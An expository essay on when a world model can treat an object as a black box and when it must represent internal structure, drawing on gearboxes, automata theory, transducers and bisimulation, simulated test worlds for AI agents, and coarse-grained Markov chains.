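# Levels of abstraction in world models: when a model of an object's external behaviour is enough and when its internal structure must be represented

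## Modelling an object from outside or from inside

A world model predicts how an environment will develop, usually given the actions of an agent in it. It can be learned from data, like a neural network that predicts a robot's next camera image from the current image and the motor command, or built by hand, like a physics simulation of the same robot. The builder of a hand-built model decides how much of each object to represent, while training determines this in a learned model. For some purposes the model only needs to predict how an object responds when something acts on it, but for others it must represent the object's internal parts and how they interact.

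John Wentworth (2019), in the LessWrong essay *Gears vs Behavior*, illustrates the choice with a gearbox that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. In his example, hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of recorded rotations. The best teams' combined model predicts the held-back data almost perfectly, but it doesn't represent the gears. Somebody else ignores the contest, opens the box and counts the teeth on the gears.

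Suppose the gears sit in a row, with 40 teeth on the crank's gear, 20 on the wheel's and some number $N$ on the one between. Meshed gears advance by the same number of teeth, so the wheel turns $(40/N)\times(N/20)=2$ times for each turn of the crank, whatever $N$ is. At ordinary speeds the contest model and the tooth-counter give the same answer. Now suppose a motor drives the crank faster than any hand did. The contest model will still be right if it amounts to the rule "twice the crank", but there is no reason to trust it at the new speed if it amounts to a large store of remembered pairs, and its contest score does not show which it is. Counting the teeth gives a reason to expect the ratio to hold. Wentworth concludes that knowledge of the gears removes the problem, which is a little too strong, because predicting the speed at which a tooth shears off requires knowledge of the steel, not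 just a count of teeth.

The difference between the two is clearer when someone changes a gear. If a 10-tooth gear is put on the wheel, the ratio becomes 4. The tooth-counter can work this out before anyone turns the crank, but the contest model keeps predicting 2 until somebody collects new data. If someone instead replaces the middle gear with one of a different size, moving the shafts to fit, the ratio stays at 2. The contest model's prediction is then correct, but nobody could have known that from the model alone.

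### Terms

A *component* is a part of the modelled world that the modeller treats as a unit. If that world is a mill, the gearbox is a component. A person or a computer program can also be one. The component's *interface* consists of the inputs through which the rest of the world affects it (the crank), the outputs through which it affects the rest of the world (the wheel), and the statistical relation between them. An *external model* predicts the outputs from past inputs and outputs without representing anything inside the component. The contest winner is an external model. A *structural model* represents at least some of the inner parts and how they affect one another.

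Wentworth offers a test for telling a structural model from a behavioural one. A structural model could correctly predict everything visible from outside and still prove false when someone opens the box. His example is a pair of gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, that behave identically. In a simple row, only the end gears fix the ratio. Each pair of meshing gears reverses the direction, so two or four reversals both leave the wheel turning the same way as the crank. Someone turning the cranks couldn't tell the boxes apart without looking inside. There are exact theorems about when different internal structures produce the same external behaviour.

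A *query* is a question put to the model. It specifies the outcome asked about, the action considered and the error allowed. "Where will the wheel stand after ten turns of the crank, to within one degree?" is a query. "What will the wheel do if the second gear loses a tooth?" is also a query, but answering it requires a structural model. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) reports the computer scientist Jacob Andreas's ranking of models by the queries they can answer. A look-up table of the solar system returns only the answers stored in it. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

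An *intervention* is a change imposed from outside the modelled process. It can act through the interface, like the motor on the crank, or on the inside, like the new gear. Wentworth's own example of an intervention on the inside is a never-used switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, write the whole thing as a function. In the version that *WoW* (2025) gives, leaving out a term for the agent's longer-range plan, it is

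$$s_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $\theta$ the numbers that training adjusts. The *state* is whatever one must remember about the past in order to predict the future. For the plain gearbox the wheel's present angle will do. With a heavy flywheel inside, the wheel keeps turning after the hand has stopped, and the state has to include its speed as well.

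Flywheels also show that data from outside can reveal something about the inside. Wentworth points out that if the wheel's rotation depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably holds no flywheel. With enough background knowledge, one can infer more. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. A table of how often each face came up would be an external model. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes started instead from how people make dice. The last cut is the hardest to get even, and a face with more pips has lost more material. He found that the white die must be slightly short along the axis from the 3 to the 4, and that this and the pips together accounted for all the bias. Anyone who found Wolf's dice could check the length of that axis with calipers. Jaynes could not have got this result from the rolls alone,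 because it also depends on what he already knew about dice.

Mitchell finds no single definition of "world model" that the field agrees on. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a world model as a model of how the world evolves and how actions influence what comes next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls it a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. Compression leaves things out, and the internal structure of a component is an obvious thing to omit when resources are finite.

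### Three contrasts that run together

Whether a model is external or structural is independent of how detailed it is, though people often take "external" to mean rough and "structural" to mean detailed. The contest model may give the wheel's angle to a thousandth of a degree every millisecond and still be entirely external. The description "There are some gears in there, and they connect the crank to the wheel" is very coarse, but it is structural, and it is enough to predict that the wheel will stop if someone removes all the gears.

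A model can also have internal parts that don't represent the object's internal parts, though the two are easy to confuse. An orrery uses brass gears to reproduce the motions of the planets, but the gears don't represent anything in the solar system. The orrery is an external model because it reproduces those motions without containing anything that corresponds to gravity.

The confusion does more harm with neural networks, because an active research field studies their internals. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model by what is inside the network. Roughly, a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, can recover a simplified state of the world from the activity of its middle layers. To exclude cases where the network has learned nothing significant, they also require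 that the same kind of function cannot recover that state from the raw input. The definition does not depend on accuracy. In their example, a program predicts every next board position in tic-tac-toe without error by using a stored table of move sequences, and they would not credit it with a model of the game.

By that definition, a network trained on the crank and the wheel could contain a world model without representing anything inside the gearbox, if one can recover the wheel's angle from the network's activity in this way. Conversely, a printed table listing the position of every gear for every position of the crank would be a structural model of the gearbox but not a world model in Li and colleagues' sense. They note that the learned simulators that reinforcement-learning researchers call world models need not satisfy this definition.

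This is one case of a more general split between behavioural definitions, which are based on what can be observed from outside, and mechanistic definitions, which are based on how things work. Early chemists could agree that fire was a hot orange thing that cooks food, even though they wrongly believed its mechanism was the escape of a substance called phlogiston. A correct mechanistic definition is harder to find but more useful, because it supports predictions about untested cases. Interpretability researchers encountered this difference with "induction heads", small parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern. Some papers identify them by their scores on repeated random sequences and others by the circuit that does the copying, and the two definitions select slightly different parts, even in very small models. A reader who misses this can overestimate how well the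 field understands the mechanism.

### Is internal structure a matter of degree?

For Wentworth, a model either represents a system's internal structure or it doesn't. In later discussion of the essay, he said that a model does so if it divides the system into at least two parts instead of treating it as one box. His reason is that even one division commits the modeller to a claim that takes work to check. If a gearbox is modelled as two smaller gearboxes, for example, the claim is that the halves affect each other only through the shaft that joins them. If that is true, the modeller can predict what one half does after somebody hits the other with a hammer, even without data on such a blow.

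Several readers preferred a sliding scale to a yes-or-no test. One compared two ways of getting a weighted wheel to roll quickly down a ramp. An equation that covers many placements of the weights and many slopes seems to have more structure than a note of the best placement for one ramp, yet it still takes the laws of mechanics as given. Another reader objected that nearly any model short of a look-up table assumes something about the system, so almost every model would pass a yes-or-no test. In an example with prime numbers, one program stores the primes up to 20 as a list and another tests for divisors. They give the same answers up to 20, but only the second stays correct for larger numbers, although both answer the same question, whether a number is prime, and neither required looking inside anything. How far a model extrapolates and whether it represents an object's internal structure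 are therefore separate properties, even if they often go together.

In the same discussion, Wentworth allowed that one could apply the label to each level of a model instead of to the model as a whole, which seems to resolve most of the disagreement. For any single component, the model either represents its internal structure or doesn't. A model of a factory with four hundred machines might represent the internal structure of three of them, so the model as a whole can be more or less structural.

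### Where to stop

Even a detailed model of an object's internal structure has parts whose own internal structure it leaves out. A model that predicts how gears turn by counting their teeth represents each gear as a rigid disc with a certain number of teeth, and includes nothing about the metal. Economists who model a market as a set of interacting traders represent the inside of the market but not the inside of each trader. The practical question is therefore at which level to stop adding internal structure, and the older literature on black boxes is largely about this.

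Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, traces the idea of the black box to a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell and credits its prominence to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby started from a problem in electrical engineering, in which an engineer has a sealed box with input and output terminals and must work out what he can about its contents. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. Ashby held that everything the engineer can learn this way is a re-coding of his record of inputs and outputs.

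Ashby also observed that whether a machine seems to have "memory" depends partly on what the observer can see. Suppose a calculator prints 1 or 2 according to how a switch magnetised its tape ten minutes ago. An observer who can see the tape predicts the output from the tape's present condition. An observer who cannot see it predicts just as well by recalling what happened to the switch, and will insist that the machine remembers. An external model can often make up for a hidden part by keeping a longer history. Ashby thought that closed boxes were the normal case, as when a child learns to ride a bicycle without knowing about the forces between atoms that hold the pedals together.

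Glanville takes the stricter view that the black box cannot be opened at all, so a description can be judged only by whether it works, not by whether it is true. But a gearbox with a removable lid can be opened, so a description of its inside can also be checked for truth.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996, first published in 1969), Herbert Simon explains why external models work as often as they do. He describes an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its materials and organisation) and an outer environment (the surroundings in which it operates). When a system's inner environment has adapted to the outer one, through design, natural selection or deliberate choice, one can predict a good deal about its behaviour from its surroundings and goal alone. Economists, for example, predict how a firm will change its prices after a sales tax without studying how it makes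 decisions. Very different insides can also serve the same purpose, as in clocks driven by weights or batteries.

The same account indicates when such predictions fail. In easy service, an electric motor's behaviour reflects only what its users require of it. If they demand that it reverse faster than it can, its behaviour begins to depend on its construction, particularly the part that sets the limit. A bridge can be treated as a level surface for vehicles until it is overloaded, when the properties of its materials begin to matter. The motor on Wentworth's crank is a case of this kind. Simon holds that one needs only the part of the internal structure that is crucial to the abstraction in use. He thinks science could not have advanced otherwise, since chemists knew a great deal about how matter behaves before anyone had a theory of atoms.

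### Why the question matters for AI

Machine-learning systems have repeatedly done well on their training data and badly after a small change. Mitchell describes a system that seemed skilled at the video game Breakout until researchers moved the paddle a few pixels up or down, and a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer. Both systems are older and smaller than today's, and neither is a world model, but they show that a good score is weak evidence of what a system has learned.

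Researchers disagree about how much a world model learns from training on prediction. Developers typically train a model to minimise its prediction error over recorded transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation. *WoW* holds that this objective forces the model to learn physical laws and object permanence. *VDAWorld* (2025) argues, by contrast, that models that generate video produce convincing pictures but still violate object permanence, collision and causality, and that most of them have no built-in way to act physically on the scene. *VDAWorld* presents a rival method, so its criticism calls for some caution. But the gearbox example gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim in *WoW*. Two models with the same error on the recorded transitions can make different predictions for every action outside the record, and the training objective does not favour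 the correct one.

This gap is more dangerous when an agent uses the world model to plan. The agent chooses the action with the best predicted result, so if the model is too optimistic about an action nobody has tried, the agent is likely to choose it. A forecast of what will happen if everyone carries on as before never tests the model's predictions about untried actions. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes the accuracy of a model's forecasts from their physical consistency and from their usefulness for decisions.

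*Physically Viable World Models* (2026) argues that larger models alone will not fix some of these failures. It proposes that a system should build its representation to suit the query, keeping the physical distinctions that matter for the intervention being considered. On this view, no single level of abstraction suits every intervention. The paper leaves open how a system could find the right level for a given query.

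## When different insides make no difference

An external model can lose nothing when a query is only about what a component will output after a given series of inputs. One example is a push-button lamp containing a counter that advances by one at each press, from 0 to 3 and then back to 0. The lamp is lit at 1 and 3 and dark at 0 and 2.

A structural model of the lamp tracks its counter, which has four states. An external model treats the lamp as a toggle with two states, dark and lit, that switches with each press. Two states are enough to predict the light. Suppose one lamp's counter is at 0 and another's is at 2, so both lamps are dark. After one press each, the counters are at 1 and 3, and both lamps are lit. After a second press, the counters are at 2 and 0, which is the starting pair with the lamps swapped, so the lamps will match after any number of presses. The same is true of a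 pair that starts at 1 and 3. Anyone who has seen the light once can therefore use the toggle to predict every later press exactly, as long as nobody tampers with the counter.

Now suppose we rewire the bulb so that it lights only at 3. The lamp is dark at 0, 1 and 2, but it takes three presses to light from 0, two from 1 and one from 2. An exact model of this lamp therefore needs all four states. The counter works just as it did before, so how much of a mechanism a model must keep depends on both the mechanism and what reaches the interface.

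### Telling machines apart from outside

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who has a machine with a finite number of internal states, and who can feed it inputs and read its outputs but cannot open it. Moore showed that machines with different insides can give the same outputs in every such experiment, as the counter lamp and the toggle do. He also showed that if two states of an $n$-state machine can be told apart from outside, $n-1$ observations of the output are enough to do so.

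This follows from a counting argument. We first sort the states into groups by their present output. We then split any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, and repeat until nothing splits. If the outputs differ at all, we start with at least two groups, and each round that changes anything adds at least one more. There can be at most $n$ groups, so the splitting stops after at most $n-2$ rounds. Each round corresponds to one further input, so counting the output before the first input gives at most $n-1$ observations. In the rewired lamp, $n$ is 4, and telling 0 from 1 does take three looks at the light, with one press between each look and the next.

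The bound means that a short test can show how an object will always behave. Suppose a lamp has one button and at most four internal states, and we want to know whether it will always behave as a toggle. We can compare it with a two-state toggle by treating the two as one machine with at most six states. If they ever behave differently, the difference will appear within five observations. The first observation comes before any press, so four presses are enough.

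Testing an object from outside can prove that an external model is exact only if we also know something about the inside, even if only a limit on the number of states. Moore proved that for any machine and any experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in some other experiment. For example, a lamp built to go dark permanently at its 1,001st press matches an ordinary toggle lamp for the first thousand presses.

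### Memory without a mechanism

An external model still needs memory. When the rewired lamp is dark, its present output isn't enough to determine how many more presses will light it, so the model has to store the number of presses since the last flash. It can do this without representing a counter inside the lamp, because what it must store can be defined entirely from the record of inputs and outputs. Two histories count as the same state if, for every series of future inputs, they lead to the same outputs with the same probabilities. For the original lamp, once its starting condition is known, there are only two states, one for histories with an even number of presses and one for those with an odd number.

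Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, call these classes causal states. The name is a little misleading, since nothing in the definition refers to causes inside the component. If $h$ and $h'$ are two histories of inputs and outputs, $a$ stands for future inputs and $y$ for future outputs, the condition for putting them in one class is

$$p(y_{t:t+L}\mid h, a_{t:t+L}) = p(y_{t:t+L}\mid h', a_{t:t+L})$$

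for every length $L$ and every choice of $a$ and $y$.

How much of the past a predictor needs depends on the source. In one of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, a source emits 0s and 1s at random but never two 0s in a row. After a 1, either symbol is equally likely, so a predictor needs only the last symbol. In another example, the Even Process, the 1s between two 0s always come in blocks of even length. If a model uses only the last ten symbols and all of them are 1s, they don't determine whether the block began an even or an odd number of steps ago, and so whether a 0 is possible next. A window of a thousand symbols fails in the same way, though less often. Yet a model that stores a single bit, recording whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, predicts as well as any model can. Ashby's observer, who made up for a hidden tape by remembering what had happened to the switch,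 would need either an unlimited record or a well-chosen summary to predict the Even Process.

The amount of memory a predictor needs has little to do with how random the outputs are. A biased coin is unpredictable and needs no memory, while a source that alternates 0 and 1 forever is perfectly predictable and needs one bit. A predictor may also have to store more information than the past shares with the future. In the source that never produces two 0s in a row, the past and future share only about 0.25 bits, but the smallest predictor stores about 0.92 bits because it has to keep the last symbol, which only partly determines the next.

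Predictive state representations, a method from reinforcement learning, use predictions themselves as the state. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that maintains a list of probabilities, one for each of a few short core tests. A test is a finite sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of making those observations if the agent takes those actions. The designer chooses the core tests so that the probability of every other test follows from theirs. For the toggle, the single test of pressing once and seeing the light come on is enough. Its probability $q$ is 1 when the lamp is dark and 0 when it is lit, and each press replaces $q$ by $1-q$. Everything in such a state refers to something visible, so an experimenter can check all of it without opening the lamp.

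### Interfaces and transducers

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) apply these ideas to the problem of testing an AI agent in a simulated world before its release. Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, but testing a simple robot doesn't require simulating the planet's quantum dynamics. The title refers to the philosophical thought experiment in which a computer feeds plausible signals to a brain in a tank, and the brain may be unable to tell that its world is simulated.

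A simulated world's interface gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions, written $p(y_{0:t}\mid a_{0:t})$. An outcome cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. The interface doesn't depend on the agent's design or intelligence, so if two simulated worlds have the same interface, no agent can tell them apart by acting and observing.

A *transducer* is a machine that produces an interface. It has a set of memory states, and a rule $\kappa(y,s'\mid a,s)$ that gives the probability of putting out $y$ and moving to state $s'$ when the machine is in state $s$ and receives action $a$. Running the rule from a starting state $s_0$ gives

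$$p(y_{0:t}, s_{0:t+1}\mid a_{0:t}) = p(s_0)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t}\kappa(y_\tau, s_{\tau+1}\mid a_\tau, s_\tau),$$

and adding up over all the paths through the states leaves the interface. Many transducers can share one interface. At least one always exists, because the complete history can serve as the memory state. Rosas and colleagues compare that transducer to Funes, the character in Borges's story who is unable to forget anything.

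The next step is to shrink it. A *bisimulation* is a grouping of states in which the members of a group give the same outputs and move to the same groups with the same probabilities. For any two states $s$ and $s'$ in one group it requires

$$\sum_{s''\in C}\kappa(y,s''\mid s,a)=\sum_{s''\in C}\kappa(y,s''\mid s',a)$$

for every action $a$, every output $y$ and every group $C$. A modeller can then replace each group by a single state, and the interface stays exactly as it was. The lamp's groups {0, 2} and {1, 3} pass this test. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) traces the notion to the methods for minimising automata that David Huffman and Moore published in the 1950s, although David Park generally gets the credit for it.

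The equation checks the output and the next group together because two states can match on each separately and still behave differently. Suppose a box flashes red or green with equal odds at the first press. In one state it repeats that colour at every later press, and in another it switches to the opposite colour and stays there. Both states give red half the time at the first press, and both lead half the time to a future of nothing but red. They would pass separate checks, but two presses tell them apart. The definition of bisimulation that Rosas and colleagues print checks the two separately, which is too weak for transducers in general, but their definition of a reduction from one world model to another keeps the link between the output and what follows.

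They illustrate the saving with a robot that handles a deck of cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A full deck of 52 cards has about $8\times10^{67}$ possible orders. Because the robot can never learn a suit or a number, the model can group all orders with the same pattern of colours, which leaves about $5\times10^{14}$ patterns. This smaller model is still large, but it predicts what the robot will see as well as the full model does.

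### Smaller models with negative probabilities

Merging equivalent states doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. For example, a box might store two yes-or-no answers. A user can enter both answers at any time and later ask for either one, but reading one resets both to "no". The box has four states: no-no, no-yes, yes-no and yes-yes. Any two states differ in at least one answer, and a user can detect the difference by asking for that answer, so bisimulation merges none of them.

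Three states aren't enough for an ordinary transducer either. Each state has a probability $p$ of giving "yes" to the first question and $q$ of giving "yes" to the second, so we can plot it as the point $(p, q)$ in a square. Uncertainty about which of the three states the machine is in only gives points inside the triangle with those three points as corners, and a triangle inside a square can't reach all four of the square's corners.

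The four states are nevertheless redundant in another way. Adding the predictions for yes-no and no-yes, then subtracting those for no-no, gives the predictions for yes-yes. The chance of "yes" is $1+0-0=1$ for the first question and $0+1-0=1$ for the second. A program could therefore delete the state yes-yes and represent it by weights of 1, 1 and −1 on the other three. These weights give the correct prediction for every output and add up to 1, as probabilities should, but one of them is negative.

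Rosas and colleagues call a machine of this kind a generalised transducer. To measure how far it can be compressed, they count the states whose predictions are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For the two-answer box this number is three. Whenever it is below the total number of states, a linear transformation yields a smaller generalised transducer with the same interface, and practical algorithms can find it. They know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest ordinary transducer with a given interface.

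A simulator can use such a model to calculate the probability of each output, and so can draw outputs one after another, but it can't draw a hidden state that has probability −1. It therefore can't generate a history of hidden states to go with the outputs. If a test agent does something alarming, the operator can't look up what state the simulated world was in at the time.

### The smallest model an agent could learn

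A second way to get a small model is to restrict what its state may contain. Rosas and colleagues call a world model *predictive* if its state holds no information about future outputs beyond what is already in the past inputs and outputs. An agent can learn only this sort of model, since the past is all it has to learn from. They prove that merging the equivalent states of any predictive model always produces the same machine, the ε-transducer, whose states are Barnett and Crutchfield's classes of histories. It is the smallest predictive model with a given interface, and it is unique apart from the labels on its states.

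Suppose two engineers watch the original lamp. One believes that its counter runs from 0 to 3 and the other that it runs from 0 to 5, again with the light on at odd counts. When the lamp is dark, the first divides her belief between 0 and 2, and the second divides hers between 0, 2 and 4. Although they disagree about the mechanism, they make the same predictions as long as both reason correctly. Once each merges the beliefs that make no difference to those predictions, both are left with only odd and even.

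This is the trade-off between efficiency and interpretability in *AI in a vat*. Generalised transducers can use the least memory, but their states are hard to interpret. The ε-transducer may need more memory, but its states show exactly what an agent could learn through the interface. For tracing the causes of an accident, Rosas and colleagues recommend a model that also runs backwards. This works only if the next state and the action that led to it determine the probabilities of the previous state, regardless of earlier or later actions. Moving the top card to the bottom meets this condition. Shuffling does not meet it in their example, though an analyst can still work out which starting states were likely given what happened later.

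"Interpretable" has a narrow meaning here. The lamp's ε-transducer is easy to read, but it only distinguishes between odd and even numbers of presses. A repairer couldn't use it to learn how the counter works.

### A robot that is never surprised

The argument so far starts with a description of the world and simplifies it. Weinstein and colleagues start with the robot and ask what its internal states must be like if its environment never surprises it. In their deterministic setting, the robot issues motor commands, the environment changes state and returns a sensor reading, and the robot's internal state changes. They define a surprise as a pair of command sequences that bring the robot to the same internal state but produce different sensor readings. The robot can detect a surprise without access to the environment's states.

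A robot can trivially avoid surprise by remembering every command and so never returning to the same internal state, but such a robot has learned nothing. Weinstein and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the robot and its environment, taken together, can get from any combined state that arises to any other. Under that assumption, they prove that a robot is free of surprise exactly when its internal state is bisimulation-equivalent to the state of the environment. This means that internal states can be paired with environmental states so that paired states go with the same sensor reading, and any command leads from one pair to another.

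This is weaker than saying that the robot contains a copy of its environment. If the robot's only command is to press the lamp's button and its memory is a toggle, it is never surprised. Yet its two internal states correspond to the lamp's four, and nobody could tell from examining the robot that the counter has four positions. Weinstein and colleagues present their work as a relative of the Good Regulator theorem, an older result according to which an effective controller of a system must contain a copy of it. Their paper also describes cases in which the internal structure does become an exact copy, but an absence of surprise alone does not guarantee this. Their theorem also concerns all the commands the robot could give. A robot that has merely not been surprised so far is in the position of Moore's experimenter with an unfamiliar machine.

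### The unopened letter

A model that leaves out whatever makes no difference from outside can seem to omit facts that plainly exist. Dobrev (2020), in *Language for Description of Worlds*, gives the example of a letter that has arrived but nobody has opened. Assuming that nothing in the past helps to predict the text, he argues that a minimal model leaves it undecided until somebody opens the envelope, just as a computer program simulating the world could make up the text at that moment.

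Suppose a letter says "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the addressee can read it as often as she likes. One model fixes the answer when the letter arrives. It has two states, "yes" and "no", and starts in either with probability one half. Dobrev's kind of model has three states, "unopened", "yes" and "no". The first reading moves it from "unopened" to "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and it stays there. In both models, the first reading gives "yes" half the time and every later reading repeats the first. The addressee can't tell which model describes her world, so the model doesn't have to fix the letter's contents in advance.

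Dobrev's "minimal" model has more states than the two-state model because he uses "minimal" to mean that the states contain nothing redundant about the past or the future, not that there are as few of them as possible. His model is the ε-transducer of the letter, with one state for each class of histories. The two-state model isn't predictive, because its state encodes the letter's contents before anybody could have learned them. Which model is smaller depends on whether one counts states or memory. Before the letter is opened, Dobrev's model stores no text, which would save a simulator a great deal of memory for a ten-page letter or a city full of unopened post. If the past gives evidence about the contents, perhaps because the envelope comes from a university that rejects most applicants, the model has to store the resulting odds, but still not the text.

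Now suppose the letter has a second reader, a friend who opens it first, reseals it, and may tell the addressee what it says. If the simulator draws an answer at random for the friend's report and draws again when the addressee opens the envelope, the two will disagree half the time, which never happens with a real letter and an honest friend. The simulator has to draw once and keep the result. It can still wait until some output first depends on the contents, but that may now happen well before the addressee opens the envelope, when the friend reports the answer or visibly smiles at it. If separate programs simulate the two readers and cannot exchange messages, somebody must fix the text before the programs start.

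Another of Dobrev's examples shows a limit of the delayed model. In one life a person walks past a closed pot full of gold coins, and in another the closed pot is empty. The actions and observations are the same in both lives, but Dobrev counts the lives as different because only the first person missed a chance. An external model puts both histories in the same class. It can give the odds that the next such pot contains gold, but it cannot determine whether the pot the person passed did.

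### What the proofs assume

All of these results hold only for a fixed interface, and the friend with the letter changed it. If the lamp's mechanism clicks whenever the counter returns to 0, a listener can tell 0 from 2 by counting the presses before the next click, so two states are no longer enough. Outputs matter even if the modeller didn't intend them. If an agent can measure how long a simulator takes to respond, that time is also an output, and it may differ between two simulated worlds that otherwise behave identically.

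The proofs also cover every possible sequence of inputs. Suppose that holding the button for three seconds dims the light if the counter is at 2 and does nothing otherwise. The toggle is still exact for short presses, and a record of short presses, however long, would not reveal the effect of a long one. A learned model usually has the same limitation, because its training data contain only the inputs that people happened to use.

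Finally, the probabilities must match exactly. If the button fails to register one press in a hundred when the counter is at 2, but never fails at 0, the two counts are no longer equivalent and a bisimulation has to keep them separate. For somebody who can see the light, the toggle still predicts the result of the next press correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. But if that person looks once and then predicts the light after a thousand presses without looking again, two or three presses will probably have failed to register, and the toggle will be right about 50.3 per cent of the time. Grouping states that are only approximately alike therefore requires a bound on how fast such errors grow.

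## Coarse models and the cost of leaving detail out

To predict a satellite's path, a modeller needs to know how strongly the Earth pulls on it. The Earth has an iron core, a rocky mantle and oceans, but if it were a perfect ball made of uniform layers, its pull at a given distance would depend only on its total mass. Isaac Newton proved that a uniform spherical shell attracts anything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at the centre, and a layered ball is a set of such shells, one inside another. A model can then replace the planet with a single point of mass $M$, which produces an acceleration of $GM/r^2$ at distance $r$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. A satellite would orbit a hollow planet of this kind exactly as it would orbit one of equal mass with a dense core.

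The real Earth bulges at the equator because it spins. To a good approximation, the bulge multiplies the pull at a point above the equator by

$$1+\frac{3}{2}J_2\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the Earth's equatorial radius (6,378 km) and $J_2$, about 0.00108, measures how much the bulge distorts the field. At an altitude of 400 km, $r$ is 6,778 km and the correction is about 1.4 parts in 1,000. At the Moon's distance of 384,400 km it is about 4.5 parts in 10 million.

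Whether 1.4 parts in 1,000 is negligible depends on what the model is used for. The International Space Station flies at roughly this height, in an orbit tilted at about 52 degrees to the equator. The bulge turns the plane of that orbit by about five degrees a day, whereas in the point-mass model the plane never moves. An engineer can ignore the bulge when predicting the station's position a minute ahead to within a kilometre, but not when planning a docking for next week. Adding $J_2$ to the model removes most of the error. Many different interiors have the same $J_2$, and its value can be measured from satellite orbits, so the planner still doesn't need to know what the core is made of.

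Over much longer times, more of the Earth's inner workings matter. The Moon's pull raises tidal bulges on the Earth, the Earth's rotation carries them slightly ahead of the Moon, and the bulges' pull drives the Moon outwards by about 3.8 cm a year. The rate depends on friction, mostly in the oceans, which neither the point mass nor $J_2$ represents. Ignoring this drift causes an error of less than four metres in the Moon's distance after a century, but at the present rate the distance would grow by 38,000 km, or about a tenth, in a billion years.

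### Merging states

*Coarse-graining* means replacing many detailed states with fewer, each standing for a group of the originals. The resulting loss is easiest to calculate for a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone determines the probability of each possible next state. Suppose a machine is in one of three conditions each day: working (a), jammed (b) or stopped by an electrical fault (c). Each row of the table gives the probabilities for the following day.

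| Today | Working tomorrow | Jammed tomorrow | Electrical fault tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: working | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b: jammed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| c: electrical fault | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The two faults develop differently, but either way the machine has a 0.3 chance of working tomorrow. A manager who only cares whether it works can therefore merge b and c into one state, "broken", with a 0.3 chance of repair each day. The result is an exact two-state chain. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a chain *lumpable* when such a merger works. Their condition is that any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. This is bisimulation for a process that has no inputs and in which only the current group is observed.

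Now suppose electrical faults are harder to repair, so that row c becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The chance of repair is still 0.3 for a jam but only 0.1 for an electrical fault. On the first day of a breakdown the two faults are equally likely, so the overall chance of repair is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.1=0.20$. If the machine is still broken the next day, an electrical fault is more likely than a jam, partly because jams are repaired sooner and partly because they often turn into electrical faults. The chance of repair therefore falls to 0.175 that day and 0.161 the day after. In a long breakdown it settles at about 0.144, with the probability of an electrical fault at about 0.78.

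The chance of repair changes during a breakdown, so no fixed figure is right for every day. The best single figure is 0.16, which gives the correct long-run share of working days, about 44 per cent. But a machine that breaks down today is nearly twice as likely to still be broken 40 days later as a two-state model with that figure predicts. The manager could correct this by tracking how long the machine has been broken and using a different repair chance for each day. Distinguishing between b and c again would also correct it, and requires only one more state.

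### Dropped detail becomes memory

The broken machine is an example of a general effect. When a model drops a variable that still influences the variables it keeps, their past becomes relevant to their future. We can see how by dropping a variable from a pair of equations. Let $x_t$ be the temperature of the air in a room and $y_t$ that of its walls, both measured relative to the outdoors, and suppose that

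$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+by_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=cx_t+dy_t.$$

A thermostat measures only the air. Solving the second equation for the walls and substituting the result into the first gives an exact equation for the air:

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+bc\sum_{k=1}^{t}d^{\,k-1}x_{t-k}+b\,d^{\,t}y_0.$$

The first term describes the present and is what a simple model of the air would contain. The sum is memory, because air that was warm some time ago heated the walls, which now heat the air. The last term comes from the starting temperature of the walls, which the thermostat has no record of, so the term can only be treated as noise. In the 1960s the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig derived equations of this form for much more general systems.

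The size of $d$ determines how much history the model needs. If the walls are thin and $d$ is 0.1, each reading counts for a tenth as much as the one after it, so one or two past readings are enough. If the walls are thick stone and $d$ is 0.99, readings from a hundred steps ago still matter. A model can safely drop a hidden variable that quickly settles in response to the visible ones, and over short periods it can treat a very slow one as constant. The hidden variables that are hardest to leave out change about as fast as the process the model is meant to predict.

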